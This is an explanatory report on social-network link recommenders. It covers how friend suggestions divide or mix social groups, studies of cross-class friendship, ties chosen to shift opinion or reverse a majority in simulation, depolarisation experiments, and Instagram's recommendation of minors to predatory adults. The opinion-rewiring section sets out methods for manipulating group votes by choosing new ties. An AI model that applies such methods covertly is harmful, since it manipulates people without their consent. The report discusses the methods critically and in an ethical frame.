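| Common-followed | People who follow the same accounts as the user | Rises | Often changes sharply, up or down |
| Node2Vec | People whose position in the network resembles the user's | Falls | Small changes, up or down |

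None of the five algorithms used information about group membership, yet the same algorithm could help or harm the minority. When both groups had an equally strong preference for following their own members, the first three algorithms directed more follows to the majority, and the minority lost prominence. When the minority had a stronger preference for its own members than the majority did, the same three could raise the minority's prominence.

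Of the five algorithms, Node2Vec seems the fairest in how evenly it spreads attention. But when both groups started with ties mostly to their own members, Node2Vec and the common-followed method kept adding ties inside the minority, which Ferrara and colleagues say "induces segregation". Someone who wants a minority to be prominent might choose a different algorithm from someone who wants groups to mix. The ranking of the five is also provisional, since no real population accepts every top suggestion and the researchers did not test the algorithms on real networks.

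In the simulations in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), friend-of-friend suggestions lowered clustering and made two groups mix more, while a recommender based on similarity raised clustering and made them mix less. The friend-of-friend result seems to contradict the two-hops findings because the two recommenders choose differently among friends of friends. The two-hops algorithm picks the person whom the user can reach by the most routes, who is likely to be in the middle of the user's own circle. Zhang and colleagues' version picks a friend of a friend at random. Knowing only that a platform suggests friends of friends therefore gives little indication of how it will affect a community. A platform that ranks by mutual friends is closer to the two-hops version.

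### What remains after the suggestions stop

Ferrara and colleagues' networks changed only through recommendations. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, newcomers also kept arriving, and each met some strangers and then some of those strangers' friends. Existing members received suggestions for a limited period and accepted half of them. For comparison, the researchers ran the same network without suggestions, which nobody can do with a real community.

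After the suggestions stopped, their effects on clustering and group mixing faded slowly. If a recommender has introduced Ana to Jon, a newcomer who befriends Ana may meet Jon through her, forming a tie that would not exist without the recommended one. Such ties made up a growing share of newcomers' friend-of-friend ties while the recommender was on, and that share stayed the same after the researchers turned it off. When they blocked newcomers from meeting people this way, the network returned towards its natural course faster.

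Friend-of-friend suggestions had a different effect on inequality in the number of ties, reducing it at first and then raising it steeply once the suggestions stopped. Older members kept the extra ties they had gained, while each new arrival started with few, so the well-connected became a shrinking minority. This reversal largely depends on people keeping every tie. The later rise was smaller in a version where each new tie replaced an old one.

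These results cast doubt on the usual ways of evaluating a recommender. In the simulations, clustering fell as the network grew, with or without suggestions. A before-and-after comparison would have estimated the effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering at about twice its true size, and made the similarity-based recommender seem to lower clustering when it had raised it. Even after a correction for interference between members, randomised tests overstated the similarity-based recommender's effect on group mixing and understated that of friend-of-friend suggestions.

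The effect of recommendations also depends on when they begin. In the simulations in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), early recommendations reached users before they had formed ties of their own. When recommendations began later, bridges between clusters already existed, and the recommendations tended to preserve them. If the model is right, a platform should be most careful with new members, though they also have the fewest contacts.

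There is little evidence from live platforms, and most of it is old. Zhang and colleagues summarise a 2010 experiment on SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, in which several recommenders reduced group homophily. People accepted friend-of-friend suggestions most often but interacted least with those contacts. A comparison of Twitter before and after it launched "Who to Follow" in 2010 found that everyone gained followers and that the most popular users gained most. Ferrara and colleagues report that recommendations on Flickr and Tumblr favoured popular users, but Zhang and colleagues report from the same study that recommended links were less biased towards them.

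The experiment on X is the strongest live test from 2025 and 2026, but it tested a cue rather than a recommender. No platform appears to have published a live trial from those years testing whether its friend suggestions divide or mix social groups. The reported results of LinkedIn's weak-tie experiments, which ended in 2019, concern effects on jobs.

### When friends of friends bring groups together

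Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* that if similar people tend to be friends already, then friends of friends who are still strangers are disproportionately dissimilar. They argue that many researchers overlooked this when they assumed that triadic closure, in which friends of friends become friends, makes segregation worse because a friend's friends are probably similar too.

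In the ten-person office, only one of the 15 friendships (7%) crosses floors. Ten pairs have a mutual friend but are not yet friends themselves, and four of those pairs cross floors: Eve with Gita, Eve with Hugo, Farid with Cara, and Farid with Dan. A recommender that picked one of the ten at random would suggest a cross-floor friendship 40% of the time, so it would make the office more mixed than it is now. It would still mix the floors less than a recommender that picked at random from all pairs who are not yet friends, which would suggest a cross-floor friendship 80% of the time.

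Abebe and colleagues prove that, in large networks where people in the same group are more likely to have a tie, closing a random open triangle raises the share of ties that cross groups. When the groups are equal in size, it raises that share by less than adding a tie between two random strangers would. Both sides in the older dispute can therefore be right, because they compare closure with different alternatives. Ties between random strangers are also a demanding standard, since few people would otherwise meet a random sample of their community. Closure can do better than a more realistic alternative, in which new ties already favour similar people, provided that the network is not too segregated to begin with.

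The result also depends on picking among friends of friends without favouring one's own group. In the office, four pairs have two mutual friends, and in each pair both people are on the same floor. A recommender that ranked by number of mutual friends would suggest those four pairs first, and none of those suggestions would mix the floors.

People's own choices can have the same effect. Suppose two large groups are equal in size and 80% of everyone's ties stay inside their group. A friend's friend is in one's own group if both steps stay inside or both cross, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The other 32% are in the other group, compared with 20% of existing friends. If people accepted suggestions from their own group about 1.9 times as often, the new ties would split 80 to 20 and mixing would stay where it was. With any stronger preference, closure would add to segregation.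 (This ignores friends of friends who are already friends, which would raise the threshold a little.)

At the university, each extra point of similarity raised the odds of a tie between people with a mutual contact by about a quarter, a preference well below the threshold. But *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* (Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) found less encouraging evidence in five decades of scientific collaborations and citations. It compared versions of a model against the gender disparities in physics and computer science. In the version that fitted best, scientists favoured their own gender, and already popular colleagues, even among friends of friends.

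In the simulations with a 20% minority, closure with this bias did not change segregation when people preferred their own group. Only unbiased closure lowered it. Closure also made the number of ties more unequal in most settings, because well-connected people appear more often among friends of friends. A recommender that mixes two groups may therefore still concentrate attention on a few people in each.

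Closure also cannot create the first link between groups. If nobody upstairs knew anyone downstairs, friend-of-friend suggestions would never connect the two floors. Abebe and colleagues modelled an organiser, such as a university assigning dormitories, who changes only newcomers' first contacts. When those contacts were more mixed, the mixing spread as people met their friends' friends. If the organiser later went back to the old pattern, the effect on the whole network faded as the network grew, much as the Swiss introduction day's effect did.

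### Friendships across income groups

The best-known evidence in favour of more mixing concerns income. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) studied 21 billion friendships using data on 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They ranked people by socioeconomic status, which combines measures such as education and neighbourhood income. People in the lower half had 38.8% of their friends in the upper half, compared with 70.6% for people in the upper half.

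Among people in the lower half by socioeconomic status, the share of friends from the upper half was one of the strongest predictors yet found of whether poor children in an area would earn more as adults. The researchers estimate that children from lower-half families would earn 20% more as adults if they grew up in counties where such friendships were as common as they are where the average child from an upper-half family grows up. Neither volunteering nor how tightly friends clustered together strongly predicted mobility.

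The 20% comes from a correlation between places, and counties with many such friendships differ in other ways. A companion paper, *Social capital II* (2022), partly addresses this by using earlier estimates of how much each county itself affects children's later incomes, based on families who moved. Counties with more contact across class lines had better effects on those incomes, but the measures of contact explained only 3% of the variation in the estimates.

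The companion paper also gives two main reasons why lower-half people have fewer upper-half friends, exposure and friending bias. Exposure is the share of upper-half people in the schools, workplaces and other groups that someone belongs to. Friending bias is how far a person's friends in a group fall short of that share. If half of a school's students are from the upper half but only 40% of a lower-half student's school friends are, the bias is 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 20%. Chetty and colleagues calculated that lower-half people would close 54% of the gap if they made friends in the same kinds of settings as upper-half people and had the same exposure there. Friending bias accounts for the other 46%, so perfectly mixed schools and neighbourhoods would leave almost half of the gap.

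Friending bias covers anything that keeps people in the same group apart, including snobbery and a school's decision to teach stronger and weaker students separately. It was 17% in neighbourhoods and slightly below zero in religious groups, and the same churchgoers showed much more of it elsewhere. Bias was also higher in larger groups. Settings seem to matter a good deal, which is a reason to think someone could change them.

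Changes in exposure lead to friendships. Chetty and colleagues compared year groups within the same high school, whose share of rich students varies largely by chance. When the share of students from the richest fifth of families was 10 percentage points higher, their share among the friends of the poorest fifth was 8.9 points higher. The effect was weaker in schools with more friending bias, and across schools the bias was highest where richer and poorer students were about equal in number. The same problem may have arisen in the Air Force Academy's designed squadrons, which were half weak students and half strong ones.

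These findings suggest that a recommender has two separate tasks, raising exposure and reducing friending bias. Showing poorer users more people who are richer than they are raises exposure, although only on a screen. Reducing friending bias is harder because two people from different classes usually have fewer mutual friends, so they rank lower on each other's lists and, when they do appear, see fewer mutual friends as a reason to connect. Chetty and colleagues used Facebook friendships as a stand-in for real ones and say that their data do not show how Facebook itself affects mixing.

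### Teammates and opponents

Randomised sports leagues can directly test whether arranged contact leads to friendship. In 2020 the political scientist Salma Mousa reported an experiment in northern Iraq with Christians who had fled the Islamic State. She randomly assigned them to amateur football teams that were either all Christian or included Muslims. Players with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, to train with Muslims six months later, and to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event. The contact changed how they treated people in the league much more than how they treated strangers.

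In a 2021 study of month-long cricket leagues in India, the economist Matt Lowe randomised the caste mix of teams and the caste of their opponents. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste less. Playing against men from other castes generally reduced such friendships. Both teammates and opponents met men from other castes, but only teammates needed each other to win, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference.

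Neither league used software, and both involved only men playing sport, so the results apply only loosely to recommenders. But a suggested contact comes with no shared task, which makes it a weaker form of contact than being on a team. It may be closer to playing against someone if the two people want the same job, which is quite likely on LinkedIn. Platforms that want ties across groups might do better to suggest a joint project or a small class than another profile, and the findings on Danish social groups and the US Naval Academy's shared courses support this idea.

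### What equal exposure asks of a minority

Unlike income halves, most social groups differ in size. In the earlier community of 20 minority and 80 majority members, everyone has ten friends and 80 friendships cross between the groups. That is half the number expected under random mixing, so a rule designed to achieve such mixing has to double it.

| Friends per person | Minority member | Majority member |
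|---|---|---|
| Own-group friends now | 6 | 9 |
| Own-group friends under random mixing | 2 | 8 |
| Friends to replace | 4 | 1 |

If everybody keeps to ten friends, each minority member has to replace four friends from their own group and each majority member one. Friendships within the minority fall from 60 to 20, and those within the majority from 360 to 320. Minority members have to replace more because there are four majority members for each of them, so when majority members gain an average of one minority friend, minority members gain an average of four majority friends. For people who rely on each other for a language, a religion or protection from hostility, losing two thirds of those friendships is a large sacrifice, whatever the moral case for integration.

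"Equal exposure" could also mean that everyone's list of ten suggestions contains five people from each group. Minority members would then make up 500 of the 1,000 suggestions, so each would appear on 25 lists, while each majority member would appear on about six. This would greatly increase both the minority's visibility and the number of invitations its members have to answer. Friendships could not reach the same balance. If each of the 80 majority members had five minority friends, that would make 400 friendships, or 20 for each minority member, who has room for only ten.

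A model of professional networks, *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (2025), finds that suggestions across groups raise average welfare, and that a list containing only such suggestions does better than a mixed one. A platform that adopted such a rule would need to report suggestions, invitations and lost ties separately for each group, because average welfare can rise even when one group does most of the work of connecting. It could also limit how often it suggests any one person, as a counterpart to LinkedIn's guaranteed minimum of invitations. If each person could appear on at most ten lists, majority members would see at most 2.5 minority members each on average, and would reach that figure only if the software never suggested minority members to one another.

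## Adding ties to move a group's opinion

People's views depend partly on whom they listen to, so a recommender that changes who is tied to whom can also change what a group thinks. It may do this by accident, just as friend suggestions can divide or mix social groups. Researchers have also studied how someone could do it deliberately by choosing which ties to add. In their simulations, adding a modest number of ties can sometimes reverse a majority without anyone making an argument.

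### Three people and one new tie

Much of this work uses a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has a starting view, written as a number from 0 to 1, and never entirely gives it up. They keep adjusting the view they express until it settles at a mix of their starting view and their contacts' views:

settled view = (1 − λ) × starting view + λ × average settled view of contacts

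Here λ is the person's susceptibility, the weight they give to other people's views. People in this model can go on disagreeing, whereas in older models without the starting view, a connected group usually ends up in agreement.

Suppose Lena, Max and Nora are about to vote on closing their street to cars. Lena is firmly against it (0), Max leans against it (0.4) and Nora is firmly in favour (1). Anyone above 0.5 votes yes. They don't know each other yet, and each will give a new contact the same weight as their own starting view, so λ is one half.

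| New tie | Lena | Max | Nora | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| Max and Nora | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Lena and Max | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Lena and Nora | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

If Max and Nora become friends, Max settles at 0.6, halfway between his starting view and Nora's new one. Nora settles at 0.8, halfway between her starting view and Max's new one. The plan to close the street then passes by two votes to one. If Max befriends Lena instead, he moves further against the plan and it fails. So whoever introduces Max to one of the two women decides the vote.

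The mean never changes because influence is equal in both directions, so Max gains exactly what Nora loses. A survey that reported only the mean would not show the change in opinions. The median, the view of the middle person, shows which side has the majority.

The result depends on how open people are to influence (λ). If λ were below 0.2 for both Max and Nora, Max would stay under 0.5 even after meeting her. The result also depends on whether the tie runs both ways. On X, Max could follow Nora without her following him back. He would then settle at 0.7, she would stay at 1, and the mean would rise to 0.57.

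### Reversing a majority in simulation

Adding ties to shift opinion is an established research problem. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes work on choosing new ties between "leaders" whose opinion is 1 and their followers to maximize the group's total opinion. In *Rewiring the Majority* (2026), Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues instead looked for sets of new follows that would move the median opinion across 0.5, because elections and referendums depend on how many people are on each side.

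Finding the smallest set of added follows that switches a group's majority opinion is provably NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is quick on every network. This gives communities little protection, because approximate methods often succeeded. On three real networks, Biondi and colleagues took people's starting views from their political leaning or online behaviour, and added follows until the majority switched.

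| Network | Accounts | Existing ties | New ties that reversed the majority | New ties per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 553 | 17,938 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 19,184 | about 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter users | 548 | 7,276 | 27% | 3.6 |

They compared this with changing individuals directly, by making some people impossible to sway and others easier to sway. On the blogs, that approach never reached the target. The blogs formed two political camps with few links between them, so changing a few bloggers in one camp had little effect on the other, whereas new links let views spread between the camps.

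The other three networks were a karate club, a set of Facebook friendships and an artificial network of 100 people in two communities. In the artificial network, 20 people held the favoured view. When all 20 belonged to one community, the median started lower than when they were scattered, because few ties carried their views to the other community. New ties then moved the median further, probably because they exposed outsiders to a group who reinforced each other's views. Segregation may therefore slow the ordinary spread of a view while giving more power to whoever chooses the ties between communities. But the typical run reached 0.5 in only one of the four set-ups on this network.

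These simulations differ greatly from a real electorate. Biondi and colleagues assumed that people accept every suggested tie and never drop an old one. In the main runs, everyone gave 80% of the weight in forming their opinions to the accounts they followed. The outcome also depended on who was easily swayed. On the Twitter network, no method reached the target when the most prominent users were also the most susceptible, because the people meant to spread the favoured view were themselves swayed away from it.

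Methods that used data on people's opinions generally beat those that used only the shape of the network. Such data are no longer hard to get. In *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread*, DeBuse and Warnick (2024) had GPT-4 and twelve volunteers rate the opinions in 25 social media posts on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average rating differed from the volunteers' by 0.02 on religion, 0.11 on sport and 0.18 on science.

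### Ties meant to reduce polarisation

Other researchers use the same technique for aims that many people would approve of. Rácz and Rigobon's *Towards Consensus* (2023) studies how a central planner could alter a network to make it less polarised. Everall, Frei and Ringsmuth's *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (2023) has the more specific aim of speeding up cooperation on problems such as climate change.

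In the paper's first version, 1,089 simulated people had about eight ties each, and most started out unwilling to conserve a shared resource. As they influenced their contacts, clusters of like-minded people formed two opposed camps, which then slowly broke up where they met. The camps broke up faster when people gained ties to those who disagreed with them and dropped old ties at random. When people gained ties to those who agreed with them, the camps broke up more slowly than if nobody's ties had changed. It hardly mattered whether the new contact was a friend of a friend or someone from a distant part of the network.

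The 2025 revision adds networks from Facebook and Twitter. On these networks, ties between people who disagreed could speed up consensus by about 20%, even when up to a third of the population reacted to opposing views by moving further away from them. Random rewiring led to more cooperation than seven of the eight more elaborate methods, and a platform can do it without recording anybody's politics.

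In this simulation, however, "depolarisation" means bringing everyone to a chosen side, not to the middle. Everyone ends up cooperating because the model includes a slight, constant push towards conservation, which represents influences such as policy and media coverage. If the push ran the other way, the same ties would presumably speed everyone towards using up the resource. The majority shifts from opposing conservation to supporting it, which is the kind of reversal that Biondi and colleagues set out to produce.

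### Ties meant to make a crowd more accurate

Whoever adds the ties can aim for a good answer without choosing what it is. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) tried this with 704 people in 44 groups of 16 in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*. Each group estimated the chances of ten future events, such as the United States rejoining the Paris climate agreement by 8 February 2021. Participants first answered alone, then went through four rounds in which they saw some of the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own.

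In a quarter of the groups, the ties stayed fixed. In the others, software changed who saw whom between stages, using one of three rules:

- One rule found which side of 50% the group's average was on, and showed the most extreme estimate on that side to the three people furthest from it.
- Another, called "polarize", stopped the people with the highest and lowest estimates from seeing anyone else's, and showed their estimates to people in the middle.
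- The third paired everybody with a new partner at each stage.

The reason for protecting disagreement is a piece of arithmetic:

group's squared error = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose Lena, Max and Nora's numbers were forecasts of an event that then happened, so the right answer was 1. Their average forecast of 0.47 has a squared error of 0.28. Tying Max to Nora lowers the members' average squared error from 0.45 to 0.40, but it lowers the variance of their forecasts by the same amount, from 0.17 to 0.12, so the squared error of the group's average stays at 0.28. To improve that average, software has to make influence uneven, which is why two of the three rules used one-way ties.

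The experiment did not show that this works. In Burton and colleagues' preregistered test, the four kinds of group did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.503). The groups with fixed ties had an average squared error of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, so there was little knowledge to share. In an unregistered analysis comparing each group's accuracy before and after it communicated, the "polarize" rule did better than fixed ties (p = 0.044), but that advantage disappeared under two other measures of error. The study also had little more than half of its planned 1,280 participants.

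In further simulations, based on real people's guesses in 54 earlier tasks, the best rule seemed to depend on how lopsided the first guesses were. On average across the tasks, the rules and the fixed ties were almost equally accurate. Burton and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and do not recommend using these algorithms in practice.

In their simulations, they assumed, based on an earlier experiment, that people who see others' estimates keep about three quarters of the weight on their own at each stage. In *Rewiring the Majority*, Biondi and colleagues left only a fifth of the weight on people's starting views. These are different quantities, since the first applies to each round and the second to the final result, but the gap suggests that real majorities would be harder to move.

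### What happens when people hear the other side

In a well-known experiment, exposing people to opposing views seemed to make them more polarised. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow a bot for a month, starting in October 2017. The bot relayed messages from politicians, organisations and commentators on the other side. The final sample was 691 Democrats and 529 Republicans, according to Salon's *Exposure to opposing views on Twitter might actually increase polarization* (2018).

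Bail told the radio station CAI that Republicans became much more conservative. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance. Participants knew that the bot would post 24 times a day, but not that it would post messages from the other party. The researchers thought that people might have been more receptive to messages from ordinary users, because political elites are more polarised than the public (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

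Later work suggests that this backfire is far from inevitable, though agreement is also rare. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced people's dislike of that side. Santoro and Broockman paired supporters of opposing American parties for video calls on assigned topics. Talking about their perfect day greatly reduced their dislike of the other party, but such effects usually faded and did not change attitudes to democratic norms. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* that people's expectations of partisans affect polarization. This may help explain Bail's result, since messages from party leaders are roughly what an opponent would expect.

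The closest real case to matching by opinion is *Deutschland spricht* ("Germany talks"), which the news site ZEIT ONLINE started. In autumn 2018, thousands of people across Germany each met a stranger for a political conversation lasting several hours. According to the research institute IZA, the evaluation compared them with people who had registered but whose meeting fell through. Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2025) found that talking to a like-minded stranger made people's views more extreme, while talking to someone with opposing views did not bring the two sides' views closer. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Face-To-Face Conversations on Polarization* (Heuser and Stötzer, 2022), found that meeting someone with opposing views reduced negative attitudes towards the other side.

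These people had volunteered to meet a stranger and talk politics. Most platform users have not, and many will refuse. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) used human-looking bots, each with a stated party, to follow ordinary users. In one experiment, users were about 12 times as likely to block a bot from the other party as one from their own. In another, they were about four times as likely to block a bot from the other party as a neutral one. In a follow-up survey, people said a main reason for blocking was that they did not want to see anything the account posted. Blocking is worse for a planner than an ignored suggestion because it rules out the tie in future.

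People therefore resist the ties most needed to reduce polarisation and readily accept ties to those who already agree with them. This makes it easier for an organiser to harden a group's views than to reduce polarisation.

The best evidence that software can shift opinions partly by changing ties comes from an experiment on X's feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The switched users' views on policy and current events also moved to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. If a group's views formed a bell curve centred on the dividing line,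 a shift of that size would turn an even split into about 55 to 45.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, seemingly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change in either direction, so the study gives no reason to think many people would have switched their vote. The algorithmic feed also showed users conservative posts directly, and Gauthier and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of those posts from that of new follows.

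### Aim, secrecy or method

DeBuse and Warnick note that the same methods can offset an unhealthy degree of homophily or introduce people with common interests, but can just as easily do harm. The method alone therefore doesn't determine whether a use is acceptable. Max and Nora's friendship is the same tie whether the person who introduced them wanted a car-free street or a less divided street.

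The aim matters more, but people can describe an aim flatteringly. The tie between Max and Nora narrows the range of views from 1 to 0.8, so a planner who wanted the street closed could truthfully call it depolarising. Tying Lena to Nora would have narrowed the range to 0.33 without changing the vote. A fair test is whether whoever set the target would be equally content if the other side won. Burton and colleagues pass, since they wanted the right answer, whatever it was. So does *Deutschland spricht*. The simulated conservation campaign fails, so supporters of conservation should argue for it openly, even if the cause is good.

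*Softening online extremes using network engineering* is harder to judge. In its pilot study, software assembled anonymous online groups with diverse opinions, and extreme views softened. The scheme does not require the groups to agree, which is in its favour. But its creators hope to run it automatically and at scale, and then it matters whether members know why the software grouped them.

Secrecy is easier for outsiders to check than motives. The ethical codes that DeBuse and Warnick recommend call for informed consent and transparency, and one from the Association for Computing Machinery adds that people should be able to contest what an algorithm does. Burton's participants gave informed consent, and the Germans had signed up to be matched. Bail's participants agreed to follow a bot without knowing its purpose, which is tolerable in a month-long study of paid volunteers but would not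 be in a permanent platform feature. A platform that openly chose friend suggestions to win a referendum would still be wrong, because the result would bind people who had never used it.

The case of X shows that good intentions and published rules are not enough. Gauthier and colleagues do not show that anyone at the company set out to make users more conservative, and X had released its source code a few months before the experiment. Outside researchers still had to run a randomised trial to find out which way the feed was moving people. X could have run the same trial itself, with many more users.

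## Instagram's recommendation of minors to predatory adults

In 2019, Meta, which owns Instagram, studied whom Instagram recommended to adults who prey on children. The results drew wide attention in May 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, presented them in an antitrust trial.

### What Meta found in 2019

Executives received the report, "Inappropriate Interactions with Children on Instagram", that June. It covered accounts that Meta had identified as predatory towards children and called "groomers". Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram suggested groomers follow, compared with 7% for adults in general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025). Over three months, Instagram suggested 2 million minors' accounts to groomers.

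The 2 million accounts each appeared in a groomer's suggestions. The published figures don't show how many of those children the groomers went on to follow or message. It is also unclear whether Meta had flagged the groomers before Instagram made the suggestions or identified them only for the analysis. If it had flagged them beforehand, Instagram was suggesting children's accounts to people Meta already distrusted. Any groomers Meta missed would have counted as ordinary adults.

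The same report analysed 3.7 million user complaints about inappropriate comments. About a third came from minors, and 54% of those, roughly 670,000, were about an adult. Nothing links those comments to suggested follows. The closest evidence of a link is an internal chat from October 2020, in which a Meta employee wrote that "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". That figure comes from one message, with no account of how it was calculated.

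### How the software gets there

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in the state's lawsuit against Meta, includes the chat message as evidence. It also includes a June 2019 Meta test, which found that people who followed minors' accounts received suggestions for similar accounts, along with photos of teenagers. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the court that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", and that this is also true when the interest is little girls.

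An invented example shows how quickly this can build up. A man follows 40 accounts, eight of which (20%) belong to children, and the software suggests 40 more in the same proportions. He follows half of the children it suggests and one in eight of the others, which adds four of each. Children are now 25% of the accounts he follows, so they make up 25% of the next 40 suggestions. If he responds at the same rates, the share rises to about 30%. This can happen without the software having any information about anyone's age, because it bases its suggestions on the accounts he already follows.

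Some recommenders also use other people's follows, treating two accounts as similar if the same people follow both, much like the common-followed method in Ferrara and colleagues' simulations. If several predatory adults follow the same group of children, such a system will offer the rest of the group to the next adult who follows one or two of them, so each adult's follows help the others find children.

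Facebook and LinkedIn score suggested connections partly by the chance that the other person will accept, so a suggestion ranks lower if a child would probably refuse the request. Instagram lacks this safeguard because anyone can follow a public account without permission.

Instagram could have recommended minors to predatory adults without anyone at the company intending it, but lack of intent is an excuse only for the period before the company knew. In May 2018 Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work against harmful content, warned that Instagram was "behind" on problems that included child exploitation. A planning document for the first half of 2019 ruled out "major proactive work" on some forms of child exploitation for lack of resources. Rosen testified that it would be unfair to say Meta had starved the team of resources, that the team had since "grown substantially", and that the whole industry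 faced the same difficulties. All of this may be true, but the planning document still records a decision about priorities.

### Nobody asks the person suggested

When Instagram recommends a child's account to an adult, the adult can ignore the suggestion, but the child does not know about it and cannot ask to be left off the list. The child's first choice is how to respond to a new follower or message, after the adult has already found the account. This puts the child in much the same position as a third party, even though the proposed tie would include them.

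In the earlier cases, being suggested to other users was usually an advantage. LinkedIn's guaranteed minimum of invitations rests on the assumption that people want to be found, which is reasonable on a site for job seekers but dangerous for children.

Adults can also be harmed when a suggestion reveals a connection they have kept private. In 2016 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in Fusion on a psychiatrist whose patients had begun to appear in one another's "People You May Know" lists on Facebook. One patient, puzzled by all the older strangers on his list, showed it to the psychiatrist, who recognised some of them as her patients. In 2017 Hill described in Gizmodo a man who had secretly donated sperm to a couple and later saw their child among his suggestions. She also described sex workers who saw their clients among the suggested friends on their real-name accounts.

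Facebook did not explain the psychiatrist's case. One likely source of the suggestions is the address books that people upload from their phones. If two patients both have the psychiatrist's number, the software can infer that they share a contact, even if neither is her friend on Facebook. This is triadic closure applied to a person whose work depends on keeping her contacts apart. The patients may have agreed to share their own contacts, but none agreed to let other patients find out that they were in treatment.

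### Meta's changes and the people who tested them

Meta told Bloomberg Law that it had begun restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018, a year before the report. In 2021 it introduced technology to identify adults who had behaved suspiciously, such as those a teenager had blocked, and to stop them from finding, following or interacting with teenagers' accounts. It said it no longer suggested these adults to teenagers or teenagers to them. In September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and block messages from anyone the teenager isn't already connected to. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

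Béjar disputed that the protections worked. In September 2025 he, researchers from New York University and Northeastern University, and several child-safety groups published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that only eight worked as Meta described and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The tests also covered harmful content and time spent on the app, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether Instagram still suggests minors to adults. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard the New Mexico case, found that Meta had made "significant improvements to adolescent protections" during the lawsuit.

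Even if the 2021 technology works exactly as Meta described, it can act only after a teenager has blocked an adult or the adult has done something else suspicious, so someone has a bad experience first. The only way to avoid that is to stop suggesting minors to any adult they don't know, which is the rule Biedscheid chose.

### The courts

The antitrust case did not resolve any questions about children. The FTC used the 2019 report to argue that Meta's purchase of Instagram had harmed its users. After seeing the data, Judge James Boasberg asked the FTC's lawyers to move faster. He ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not proved that the company still held a monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

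New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. The jury had to decide whether Meta had been honest about the risks of its platforms, and it counted the minors who had used them without proper warning. In August, Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance, meaning that they unreasonably interfered with rights the whole public shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

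He also addressed the suggestions directly. For sextortion (blackmail, typically with threats to publish someone's intimate images), grooming and similar abuse, he found that algorithmically recommended connections between adults and adolescents cause the most significant harm. He left WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, out of the order largely because it does not recommend people or content. Instagram and Facebook must follow these rules for users in New Mexico:

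- Meta may not recommend the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to them, whatever the account's privacy settings.
- Adults may still search for a minor by name or username, so that relatives and friends can find each other.
- Adults may not message minors they aren't connected to.

The state had also asked for changes to how the algorithms work. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could optimise for other goals, such as education, safety or what users say they value. Biedscheid refused this request as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and said that granting it would probably violate the constitutional protection of free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The ban on suggesting minors is far easier to check, because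 it permits none. The order does not mention the photos of teenagers that appeared in Meta's 2019 test, though private accounts should keep most such photos out of strangers' sight.

The rule's legal basis may be weaker than the rule itself. To get past Section 230, Biedscheid relied partly on a 2024 appeals ruling that treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. Meta could argue on appeal that its friend suggestions are therefore also speech, which he had no power to ban.

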